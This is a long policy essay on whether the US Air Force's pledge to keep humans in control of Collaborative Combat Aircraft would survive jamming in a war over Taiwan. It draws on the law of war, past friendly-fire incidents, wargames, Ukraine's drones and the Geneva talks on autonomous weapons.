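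The US government has taken a similar view. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it said the central question was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. By that test, it matters little when the pilot gave permission, since a J-20 inside her box is a target she intended to attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise places the legal duties on people, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements.

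Some Air Force officers want to give machines this freedom but would start with munitions. *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington, 2021), a master's thesis by an Air Force major, compared four kinds of uncrewed weapon for a large war and found uses for all of them. It gave priority to "fully autonomous munitions" and to aircraft with a human on the loop, but not to fully autonomous aircraft, the closest match to a jammed CCA patrolling an assigned area.

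Visser's term "delegated autonomy", for a process that follows set rules "in the absence of input", describes the box well. His example of lost communications is more cautious. Two F-35As lose contact with headquarters on their way to bomb a hardened building. The pilots weigh their fuel, the threat and the risk to bystanders, change their route and decide to continue. Their cruise missiles then act without further contact. People still made the last decision after the link had failed, with a current view of the situation, and a jammed CCA has nobody aboard to do that.

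### Deciding before the shot

The claim about timing is the strongest of the three. Artillery shells land well after the gunners fire, and a cruise missile can fly for an hour after launch, but few people would say the delay removes human control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and wants new limits on autonomous weapons, also places the human decision early. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that an attack by such a weapon begins when a person activates it, because people can assess its strikes only before that point. The ICRC concludes that whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its use, allowing for any change a reasonable person could foresee.

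Setting up the box is a harder decision for the pilot than approving a shot at one track, which requires her to judge whether the aircraft on her display is an enemy. To set up the box, she has to judge whether the drone could mistake anything that might enter it in the next 20 minutes for a J-20.

### Missiles, automatic guns and mines

Armed forces already use weapons that act some time after the last human decision. The table compares the AIM-120, the mildest case, with three other weapons and with a CCA that has permission to attack any J-20 in a box.

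| Weapon | What triggers the attack | How long it can act alone | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-120 fired at a track | An aircraft near the predicted meeting point | Seconds | The pilot chose the target |
| Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone | A radar signal of a listed type | Hours | Few civilian objects send such signals |
| Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun | A fast object heading for the ship | As long as the crew leaves it on automatic | Short range, and a crew who can switch it off |
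| Naval contact mine | A hull that touches it | Months or years | Its location, and warnings to shipping |
| CCA with a box | An aircraft that the software classes as a J-20 | Until the time limit | The limits and the software's accuracy |

The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and Just Security says it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Like the CCA, it waits for a target that nobody has picked. But the Harpy attacks air defence radars, which can be identified by their transmissions and move slowly if at all, while a fighter can leave its radar off. As with the Harpy, the Air Force could permit a jammed CCA to attack only targets that transmit, in this case aircraft using a J-20's radar. This limit would make the permission safer, but Chinese pilots could defeat it by keeping their radars off and relying on other aircraft to find targets.

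A ship's automatic gun selects targets by speed and heading, without human approval for each one. This usually works because almost nothing harmless flies straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. But during a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. The plane's two crew members ejected safely. The gun's crew is on the ship and can turn it off. According to the ICRC, a human supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and many are stationary. A CCA with a jammed datalink would be moving, with no human supervising it.

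Mines are the closest match in one respect, because the people who lay them cannot know what will set them off and cannot call them back. A 1907 treaty addressed this problem by requiring floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, and anchored ones to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. The time limit on a CCA's permission serves the same purpose, but an hour would be far too long for an aircraft that covers 480 nautical miles in that time.

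The US Navy's CAPTOR, retired after the Cold War, was a more selective mine. Moored in deep water, it listened for the sound of a submarine and released a homing torpedo. Somebody had authorized attacks on a class of target in one area, and the weapon found the individual target, much as the CCA would in its box. But nearly all submerged vessels are warships, and navies can keep their own submarines out of a minefield, whereas the sky near Taiwan would be much more crowded.

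### How much the limits achieve

Limits on a permission cap the damage it can do. If a CCA carries two missiles, it can make at most two mistakes. But a limit does not establish that the aircraft inside it is an enemy, so its value depends partly on how often friendly aircraft wander in. For aircraft flying in random directions, the average number of entries is:

N = ρ × v × P × t ÷ π

Here ρ is the number of friendly aircraft per square kilometre, v is their speed in kilometres a second, P is the length of the box's boundary in kilometres and t is the time in seconds. Suppose four friendly aircraft are flying in each square of sky 200 kilometres on a side, at 250 metres a second. A box 100 kilometres on a side has a boundary of 400 kilometres. In 20 minutes, friendly aircraft will enter it 3.8 times on average, counting any that leave and return.

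If the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 50 for a J-20, the CCA has about a one-in-13 chance of targeting a friend during those 20 minutes. Twenty such boxes a day would produce an average of three errors every two days. The figures are invented, and planners would route friendly aircraft around the box, which should sharply reduce entries. But aircraft that are damaged, short of fuel or running from a missile would still cross it, and jamming would make it harder to warn them.

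Under this formula, shortening the permission reduces entries more than shrinking the box by the same proportion. Cutting the time to a quarter cuts entries to a quarter, but cutting the area to a quarter only halves them, because it halves the length of the boundary. A five-minute permission over a wide area can therefore be safer than a 20-minute permission over a much smaller one.

### Telling aircraft apart

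The third premise is sound as a comparison. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and fighter jets, from objects that become targets only through their use, such as a bus carrying troops. A bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon finds it, but a J-20 remains a military aircraft. The ICRC considers autonomous attacks on people the hardest to reconcile with the law, because a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds. An enemy pilot could also try to surrender, but at fifty miles neither a CCA nor a human pilot would probably notice.

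Identifying aircraft is easier than identifying targets on land, but it is still not easy enough. The software has to recognize an aircraft from its radar returns, heat, transmissions and behaviour. One radar technique picks out the pattern of an engine's spinning blades, but it works best from the front and needs a strong echo, and a J-20 is shaped to reflect as little radar energy as possible in that direction. An infrared sensor may show only a warm dot.

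Airliners would probably leave the area after fighting began, but not immediately. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner just after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's investigators found that the crew had not realigned its radar after moving it, and that the operator fired without permission when he could not reach his command centre. He was supposed to hold fire if that happened. A CCA could at least apply such a rule every time, if engineers had programmed it in.

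Taiwanese F-16s, Japanese F-15s and American F-35s might all be near the box. Military transponders send a coded reply to a coded radio signal, but crews may turn them off to avoid detection, and the transponders can break or lose their codes. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and even weaker under jamming, which can block either signal. Some types also resemble each other. China's Y-9 jamming aircraft have four propeller engines, and so do the C-130s that Taiwan, Japan and the United States fly. Vietnam has Russian Su-30s, which are closely related to China's J-16.

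China has turned retired J-6 fighters into drones, which could serve as decoys. A CCA with permission to attack "any fighter" could use all its missiles on these unmanned aircraft without breaking the law or exceeding the pilot's limits. A pilot watching the fight might notice that the drones flew straight and never manoeuvred, but the software could detect this only if its designers had anticipated it.

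### The Black Hawks over Iraq

Human identification can also fail. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The day's schedule had led the pilots to expect no friendly aircraft ahead of them. They checked for a coded reply and got no steady one, partly because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone. They then flew past to look at the helicopters. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, and the lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-built helicopters. The F-15s fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

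Defense Secretary William Perry summed up the investigation's findings as four failures. The pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew did not intervene, commanders had not integrated the helicopters into the wider operation, and the electronic identification systems did not work. Controllers on the AWACS had spoken to the helicopters when they entered the zone, but nobody told the F-15 pilots about them.

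Supporters of autonomy can fairly cite the 1994 case. Every person involved was in the loop, with working radios and a clear view, and software with a good library of helicopter shapes might have done better. But the case also shows the risk of setting a box. The pilots had assumed from the schedule that the zone held no friendly aircraft, and that assumption affected how they interpreted everything they saw afterwards. A pilot who sets a box makes the same assumption for the CCA. In 1994 a controller could have corrected it with one sentence over the radio, but no one can send a correction to a CCA that has lost its link.

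### The Patriots of 2003

Automatic identification failed during the invasion of Iraq nine years later. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile diving at the battery. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

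The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radar missile were too broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world rather than only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew was working largely on its own and lacked the wider picture that could have corrected the software's error.

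In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly, that the batteries had too little information from other sensors, and that the system was too automatic for the conditions, with operators trained to trust it. It recommended more human oversight. It also counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. Software that misread only one in 5,000 of those sorties would have raised about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real attacks.

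Commanders over Taiwan would face many more Chinese aircraft than that, so a larger share of the contacts would be real targets. The risk of repeated errors would remain, though. Another pair of F-15 pilots might have recognized the Black Hawks, but if every CCA runs the same software, a faulty criterion will produce the same mistake in every aircraft that meets the same conditions. Engineers who found the fault could not fix it in out-of-contact drones until the drones returned.

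### What the law of war requires

Distinction, the basic rule, requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. It is comparatively easy to follow when the targets are fighters over the sea, provided the software can recognize them. But the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to use a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it, even if the weapon happens to hit a lawful target. A pilot could therefore break the rule by opening a box while airliners are still leaving the area, if nobody has tested the software against airliners.

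Under proportionality, the civilian harm attackers expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Over empty water, the expected harm is close to zero. Over Taiwan, a burning fighter could fall on a city, so a CCA that chased its target across the coast would change the calculation the pilot had made for the sea. The boundary of the box therefore has to apply to where the wreck may land as well as where the CCA finds its target.

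Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including checking the target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Advance permission is weakest here. Suppose an AWACS crew sees an airliner with a dead transponder heading for the box. The crew has information that should stop an attack but cannot send it to the drone. US government lawyers could answer that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that recalling a drone with a jammed datalink is not feasible. The United States has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties in most detail, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

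The ICRC's reply to that argument is that instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions by themselves, and that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take steps that another weapon would have allowed. If an F-22 pilot could have made the same attack and been able to break it off, the law may require the commander to send the F-22. A commander who sends CCAs where he expects jamming therefore has to justify that choice before take-off. He may be able to, because an F-22 pilot would be risking her life and there may be few civilians in the area to protect.

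None of these rules would have protected the people in the Black Hawks or the Tornado. The law of war limits harm to civilians and to enemies who can no longer fight, and shooting down a friendly fighter by mistake does not normally violate it. Giving a CCA permission to fire can therefore be lawful and still be reckless towards American, Japanese and Taiwanese pilots. These pilots are protected mainly by the rules of engagement, the Pentagon's directive and the Air Force's promise.

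### The ICRC, its allies and the talks in Geneva

The ICRC sees a need to ban only two categories of autonomous weapon, according to Gisel, an ICRC official quoted in Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC's legal paper lists these as weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly. The ICRC would allow the rest under limits on target type, time, area and scale, in places without civilians, and with a person able to intervene. Where a person cannot intervene, the weapon would have to disable itself once it no longer served its purpose.

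A CCA permitted to attack for 20 minutes within a box over empty sea might satisfy most of that list. A fighter counts as an object even with a pilot inside, the limits are explicit, and the permission expires. Nobody could supervise the CCA after it lost its link, so control would depend on the expiry. The ICRC is much more doubtful about systems that keep learning after activation, which it considers likely to be indiscriminate by nature. If the CCA's software includes a learned agent, the Air Force would need to show that the agent does not change in flight.

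In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty called for stricter rules. Human control would have to include a responsible chain of command and the ability to deactivate the weapon, and only a human could change its targets or mission. A jammed CCA permitted in advance to attack within a box could meet the requirement on targets if its software never widened that permission. But nobody could deactivate it from outside, so it would fail the deactivation requirement unless an automatic time limit counts.

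She was speaking at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. A group of government experts had been drafting rules there since 2024. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of that December, covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Under the draft, a weapon is still autonomous when "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". The listed measures included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. A weapon had to be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" include a mechanism that disables it automatically, so the time limit on the CCA's box could have met this requirement.

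The group later revised the text. In a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains the point about parameters to delegates, saying that a weapon remains autonomous if an operator sets a class of targets and the system determines which objects in it to engage. The pilot's box fits that description. Classifying the weapon as autonomous does not make the shot unlawful or mean that the pilot made no decision, but it does mean that her limits do not amount to selecting the target. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

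The CCW Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of states at 128. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes. Before the final session, the ICRC had objected in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft no longer confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Restoring that limit would not affect a CCA that attacks only fighters, because fighters are military by nature.

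States then had to decide at a November conference what to do with the text. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported the campaign's count of supporters. The United States and Russia had argued that existing law is sufficient. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that states should choose their own forms of human control, while China's asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. On 20 November the conference extended the experts' work to 2028 without agreeing to negotiate a new treaty protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The experts still have to decide, among other things, whether the eventual rules will be binding, and the first CCAs could be close to service before they do.

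### Three permissions beside the promise

Advance permission is a human authorization in the sense that a named person allowed the use of force, within limits, and is responsible for that decision. The Air Force's promise of July 2026 is narrower, since it leaves every weapon release to a human operator who keeps control "at all times". General White's phrase in the same announcement, "pilot-defined parameters", is looser. The table compares three permissions with that wording.

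| Permission | With a working link | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this one track | Fits all of it | Fits, except for "at all times" |
| Attack any aircraft in this group of four | Fits, if choosing the group counts as deciding on each release | Fits on the same reading while the CCA can tell the four from other aircraft, except for "at all times" |
| Attack any fighter in this box for 20 minutes | Fits only White's phrase, unless the pilot approves each shot | Fits only White's phrase |

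Permission to attack a single track raises no difficulty beyond the words "at all times". Permission to attack a group of four aircraft is a borderline case. The pilot has decided that all four may be destroyed, so the order in which the CCA attacks them matters little, but it matters a great deal if she identified only one of them and assumed the rest were with it.

Permission to attack any fighter in a box is broader than the pilot's earlier permission to attack J-20s. Taiwanese F-16s and Japanese F-15s are fighters too, so the software must decide which fighters are enemies, and the easiest way is to attack any that do not identify themselves as friendly. That comes close to a weapons free order with no pilot to apply it. The pilot has accepted a risk to everyone who might cross the box, but the software selects which of them to attack. The Air Force could rule out this permission by adding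 a sentence stating that an operator selects every target before a CCA fires. If the Air Force also explained what "at all times" means, a CCA could still finish an attack on a track the pilot chose before losing contact.

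## Whether the promise would hold in a war over Taiwan

The Air Force made its July 2026 promise in peacetime, when nobody was jamming its datalinks or shooting down its aircraft. The argument that a war would undo the promise has five steps:

1. Jamming would often cut the links between pilots and their CCAs.
2. A CCA that holds its fire whenever it loses its link is worth little in a fight.
3. Commanders who were losing aircraft would therefore give the drones wider permission to fire.
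4. The software would already be able to find a target and shoot without help.
5. Human decisions would then drop out, although nobody had chosen that in peacetime.

Hardly anyone states the whole argument, but people with opposite aims accept much of it, and some welcome the result. The Mitchell Institute's *The Need For CCAs for Disruptive Air Warfare* (2024), by the retired Air Force colonel Mark Gunzinger and two co-authors, urges the Pentagon to quickly write policies that would let CCAs fire at some "appropriate, validated targets" with no human in the loop. It compares such a drone to a cruise missile that finds its target with an automated seeker. But a planner normally picks a cruise missile's target before launch, so the comparison fits a CCA chasing one approved track better than one searching an area for targets.

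Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, has warned that jamming and the speed of combat gradually push militaries towards weapons that fight without human involvement. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to prevent this, and Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a hurried rewrite of the directive will put poorly tested weapons into service.

### What the war games assumed about jamming

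The best public evidence of how planners would use CCAs near Taiwan comes from the Mitchell Institute's war games. The institute is part of the Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for the Air Force, and the players included staff from drone makers, including General Atomics. The players' enthusiasm for CCAs is therefore unsurprising, but their plans for controlling the aircraft are still informative.

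In 2023 three teams of Air Force and industry experts planned the first two weeks of an air campaign against a Chinese invasion in 2030. They could choose from ten imaginary drones, costing from under $15 million to over $40 million each. In this game and one in 2022, the organizers told players to assume that jamming would badly degrade long-distance radio links near the Taiwan Strait. The games therefore show how experienced planners act when they expect links to fail, but not how often links would fail.

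One team had to clear Chinese fighters and KJ-500 radar aircraft from the path of an American strike. It opened with 110 cheap drones carrying two air-to-air missiles each, along with 30 unarmed jamming drones, and held most of its crewed fighters back for a second wave. Human controllers would review the drones' sensor data before clearing them to attack. But the E-7 command aircraft had to stay 600 to 800 nautical miles from the strait for safety, beyond the radio horizon of a high-flying drone. Reapers and unarmed drones would relay the messages, and the players expected China to jam them.

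The team debated at length whether and when to let such drones "go autonomous", which meant hunting in an area until they found a target or the enemy shot them down. The players likened this to firing an AIM-120 with a booster. Unlike a boosted missile, though, these drones might have had no target at launch.

For its second wave, by contrast, the same team planned to fly four F-22s with eight larger drones and eight F-35s with sixteen, all within line of sight of one another to make their links hard for China to jam. Players on another team argued that reliable 50-mile links would be enough for most drones if one or two in each group carried a longer-range radio. A 50-mile link would fail against the one-megawatt jammer in the earlier example if it used an omnidirectional antenna, but would hold comfortably with a narrow beam.

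Frequent link failure is therefore a well-founded assumption for drones sent ahead under distant control, but much less so for drones flying with their pilots. The Air Force can choose between these uses. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, Gunzinger wants planners to stop assuming that CCAs always support crewed aircraft and to use them as "lead forces" too.

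Players also wanted less autonomy in the second game than in the first. In 2022 they wanted every drone to have the highest possible level. A year later a similar group, told to expect the same jamming, recommended "just enough" for each mission. The Mitchell Institute suggests that the players had come to understand autonomy better, and some were also concerned about cost. "Just enough" might still include letting a drone fire on its own on some missions, but the players did not ask for that on every mission, even though they expected bad jamming.

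### What a drone is worth if it cannot fire

Each of the larger drones in the second-wave plan carries six missiles, as many as an F-22. Four F-22s and eight of these drones carry 72 missiles, 48 of them on the drones. If a jammer cut off all eight drones before the pilots had approved any targets, a rule against firing would deprive the formation of two-thirds of its missiles for as long as the jamming lasted. With two missiles on each drone, it would lose the use of 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent. The pressure to let isolated drones shoot will therefore grow if the Air Force buys CCAs that carry more missiles.

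Yet 118 of the 562 drones that the three teams requested for the first two days were unarmed types for jamming, sensing or relaying messages. Another 402 were the cheap two-missile type, which the teams chose partly to make Chinese forces turn on their radars and fire at the wrong aircraft. Gunzinger said that China had to treat every drone as a threat. The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025) reports that players again used CCAs to harass Chinese forces and give them too many targets in a 2024 exercise, which the Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack Key to a CCA Force Design* (2025) covers.

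Decoys of this kind work only while Chinese pilots believe that a cut-off drone might shoot. The games don't measure how much worse a team would do if its cut-off drones held fire, because the teams had different missions and no team fought the same battle under both rules.

The Air Force also would not have 562 CCAs to use up in two days, since it hopes to own about 500 by 2032. It is buying reusable jets that cost far more than the throwaway drones the teams preferred. A commander with fewer, more expensive drones would find it harder to risk them as bait. He would have more reason to want each one to fire its missiles, but also more reason to keep it near a pilot who could manage it.

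### Pressure from losses

A later wargame suggests how hard-pressed the commander might be. *Rebuilding America's Air Force* (Gunzinger and Penney, 2026) describes a June 2025 game that simulated a war over Taiwan in 2035. One American team had a partly modernized Air Force. The other had a force that would need much more funding, with 40 F-47s and about three times as many B-21 stealth bombers. The organizers judged that the first force would fail to stop the invasion and the second would succeed "by the thinnest of margins". Neither could have sustained a long war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*.

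Losses on that scale are a plausible reason to loosen the rules. American doctrine already lets commanders accept weaker identification, and a greater risk of hitting friendly forces, when many attackers arrive at once. But the organizers estimated that Chinese missiles would destroy more American aircraft on the ground than Chinese fighters would in the air, and letting CCAs fire without a pilot's approval would not protect parked aircraft. Missile defences, shelters and bases farther back would do more to reduce those losses.

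Flying from those distant bases, both teams had too few aircraft to stay over the strait continuously, so they attacked in surges, which the Air Force calls pulses. China used the gaps to move troops and regroup. Gunzinger and Penney want CCAs based on the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, to keep attacking between surges. They intend to team these drones with piloted aircraft, but the gaps exist because there are too few piloted aircraft to fill them. CCAs patrolling during a gap are therefore the most likely to have no pilot controlling them, even without jamming.

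Losses can also make commanders stricter. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, crews were ordered to keep their launchers on standby, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Ten days later, a battery that believed a ballistic missile was approaching brought its launchers to ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired, killing the American pilot Nathan White. A CCA force might similarly tighten its rules after a friendly-fire death and relax them when a threat appears, but a new restriction could not reach drones already out of contact.

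### Ukraine's answer to jamming

The war in Ukraine is the clearest recent case of armed forces giving weapons more autonomy because of jamming. Ukraine's most common attack drones are small quadcopters that a soldier flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Jammers near the target often cut the video in the last part of the flight. Hills and buildings often do too, because they block the signal as the drone descends.

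Ukrainian and foreign companies responded with guidance modules. The operator finds a vehicle on the video and locks on to it, and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

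Soldiers want the technology because of these gains, but adoption took time. Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000 had AI guidance. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the software company Auterion to supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. That number is less than 1 per cent of the 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy in 2025, though other companies also supplied guidance kits.

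In the main Ukrainian practice, too, a human operator selects one vehicle as the target, and the software finishes the attack. Under Pentagon definitions such a drone is semi-autonomous, like a CCA that completes an attack on a track the pilot approved before the link failed. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that commanders will insist on letting drones finish approved attacks, but weaker evidence that they will let drones choose targets.

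Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, often 10 to 20 kilometres long, which keeps the operator in contact because radio jammers can't affect it. A jet that has to manoeuvre over hundreds of miles can't use such a cable.

| | Small attack drone in Ukraine | CCA firing at an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does alone | Steers for the last few hundred metres | Could patrol and fight for an hour or more |
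| Target | A vehicle, often slow or parked, in view of a camera | A fighter at about 500 knots, seen by radar or as a warm dot |
| Others nearby | Mostly enemy forces, beyond a known front line | Aircraft of several countries, some of them friendly |
| Price of a wasted shot | Several hundred dollars | A missile that costs about $1 million |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Thousands of attacks a week | A handful of test shots before the war |

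Time matters most in this comparison. If the software takes control of a drone 500 metres from a truck and flies it at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone hits the truck 18 seconds later, with the truck on camera throughout. In 18 seconds a fighter flying at 500 knots covers more than four kilometres, and a CCA that has lost its datalink may have to find it again among other aircraft.

Some weapons Ukraine uses do a job closer to the CCA's. Merops, an American-made interceptor drone, uses software to chase Russia's Shahed attack drones when jamming interferes with its communications. But a Shahed is about the easiest target in air combat to hand over to a machine, because it carries nobody, flies slowly and usually in a straight line, and looks and moves unlike most other aircraft over Ukraine.

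### How much would have to change

CCAs have already demonstrated many of the steps in an attack, including the missile launch. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software has flown several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), the two CCA designs were due to fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026, and the Air Force plans to release only limited details about it.

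If the software can already fly the intercept and choose the moment of launch, the aircraft needs only human approval and a reliable identification of the target to attack. Removing the approval requirement might take minutes or months, depending on where engineers put it in the system, and the Air Force has not disclosed this. Players in the 2023 game thought that adding autonomy to a drone would be quick and cheap because it needs only software, memory and processing power, though they noted that validating the code is the largest cost.

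Validation would matter most for identification, and a simple calculation shows how long it might take. Suppose the Air Force wants to be 95 per cent sure that the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy less than once in p encounters. If testers see no mistakes, they need about 3 × p encounters:

| Acceptable error rate | Encounters needed with no mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | About 150 |
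| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

At four useful encounters per flight, collecting 3,000 would take 750 flights. Simulation could supply many of them, but only if it reproduced how friendly aircraft look to the CCA's real sensors under Chinese jamming, which the Air Force would fully learn only in the war. Each major software change could require repeating much of the work.

Letting the aircraft fire on their own would therefore be technically easy, but hard to do safely. A commander in trouble might want to do it anyway, but under the January 2023 directive he would need senior approval or a waiver from Washington.

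### Friendly aircraft

Commanders also have reasons to keep a human in control, and the strongest is probably fear of shooting down their own side. Human crews make this mistake even with working radios. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier that the cruiser was protecting. Both crew members ejected safely.

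A war over Taiwan would make the problem worse because the conditions that cut off a CCA would also put friendly aircraft where they were not expected when it received its last orders. To survive missile attacks, American aircraft would fly from many small airfields and meet in the air. Players in the 2035 game worried that Chinese attacks on command networks would disrupt the timing of these meetings. Fighters, tankers and other drones would then arrive late or by unplanned routes. The 2023 players also expected that it would be hard to gather scattered CCAs into one formation.

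Friendly fire would also do serious political damage. The 2035 game left out allied forces, but Japanese and Australian aircraft would probably fly in a real war, and the United States would depend on Japanese bases. If a CCA killed a Japanese pilot, Tokyo might demand strict limits on the drones before letting them take off from Okinawa. One early mistake could lead commanders to stop using the autonomous mode for the rest of the campaign.

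### Scarce missiles

A missile fired at a decoy is no longer available for a bomber. The 402 cheap drones in the 2023 game carried about 804 air-to-air missiles. In the mid-2020s the maker of the AIM-120 was producing about 1,200 a year, for the United States and many allies. Two days of the drones' missiles would thus equal roughly two-thirds of a year's production. Players in a further Mitchell game in June 2026 had to plan with realistic limits on aircraft and munitions, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *How Big Should the Air Force Be?*

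A missile shortage gives commanders a reason to keep a human in the decision to fire, because a person who can compare several sensors will waste fewer missiles on old fighters converted into drones. A CCA that holds its fire may also bring its missiles home. This argument is weaker when the CCA is unlikely to return. If Chinese fighters are about to destroy it, firing its missiles at a doubtful target is better than losing them with the aircraft.

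### Escalation with a nuclear power

In the opening phase of the 2035 game, both sides held back to avoid a wider war. The American teams began by attacking forces that directly supported the invasion. The Chinese team hit bases on the first island chain but did not attack Guam, Australia or Alaska. A drone that nobody can recall would make such restraint harder to maintain. A CCA might chase a J-20 across the Chinese coast and shoot it down over a city, or attack a type of bomber that also carries nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would have no way to tell whether Washington had ordered the attack.

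Elbridge Colby, who led the drafting of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, argued that a war with China has to stay limited because "the alternative is apocalypse". In 2025 he became under secretary of defence for policy, one of the officials who must approve autonomous weapons. Someone with that view of escalation might well refuse to approve a drone that can't be recalled near the Chinese coast, or approve it only for use far out to sea.

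Such limits also eroded during the game. After American strikes on targets along China's coast, the Chinese team extended its missile attacks to bases across the Pacific. It later used small drones, hidden in Alaska before the war, to attack tankers on the ground there. Fear of escalation would therefore do most to keep the decision with a human in the first days of a war, because by the second week each side might see less escalation left to avoid.

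### Pilots' distrust and a place for them at the front

Pilots may refuse to hand over the decision even if commanders allow it. Penney found strong scepticism in 2022. One Air Force operator told her that, as something to take to war, CCAs were "not much farther along than PowerPoint". The president of a company developing autonomous systems complained that pilots "just don't trust the systems" and would never use what they did not trust. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025), Moscioni, a former Navy pilot, writes that a pilot must be confident that a CCA will target the correct enemy aircraft.

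Pilots will be slow to trust software whose decisions can't be explained. But the 2022 complaints were about demonstrations, and pilots have since flown with real CCAs. Experience could reduce their distrust, or lead them to give approval automatically. A pilot's reluctance also protects the human decision only when the pilot gives the permission, and no pilot would be there to refuse if a headquarters sent drones ahead in a separate wave.

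The Air Force can also respond to jammed links by sending crewed aircraft. In the 2035 game, the stronger team used F-47s and B-21s to find and attack targets without help from distant radar aircraft or satellites, and this was an important part of its narrow success. The Mitchell Institute's *Disconnected by Design* similarly describes stealthy crewed aircraft that sense, coordinate and attack independently at the front and bring CCAs with them. The pilot then stays close enough to the CCAs for a short-range link and can still exercise judgement over them when long-range communications fail.

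This reduces the need for drones that fire alone but puts more pilots in danger. It also depends on aircraft the Air Force doesn't yet have in useful numbers. Even Gunzinger and Penney, who want many more CCAs, warn that relying too heavily on technology unproven in combat adds risk.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drone warfare, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have some of the powers of a military service, including over what the Pentagon buys. Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine is that the military needs a system built to adapt, in which engineers, companies and fighting units change their equipment together and more decisions are made near the front. He did not draw the lesson that drones should choose their own targets.

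That approach has worked well in Ukraine for cheap drones, but applied to a CCA's targeting software, it would let changes reach combat faster than testers could check them. The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes from the internal memo, is to quickly build cheap unmanned forces that deliver "persistent combat power" and to focus on "winning the cost exchange". Winning that exchange means making the fighting cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. An officer judged by those measures has a reason to dislike drones that return without firing their missiles.

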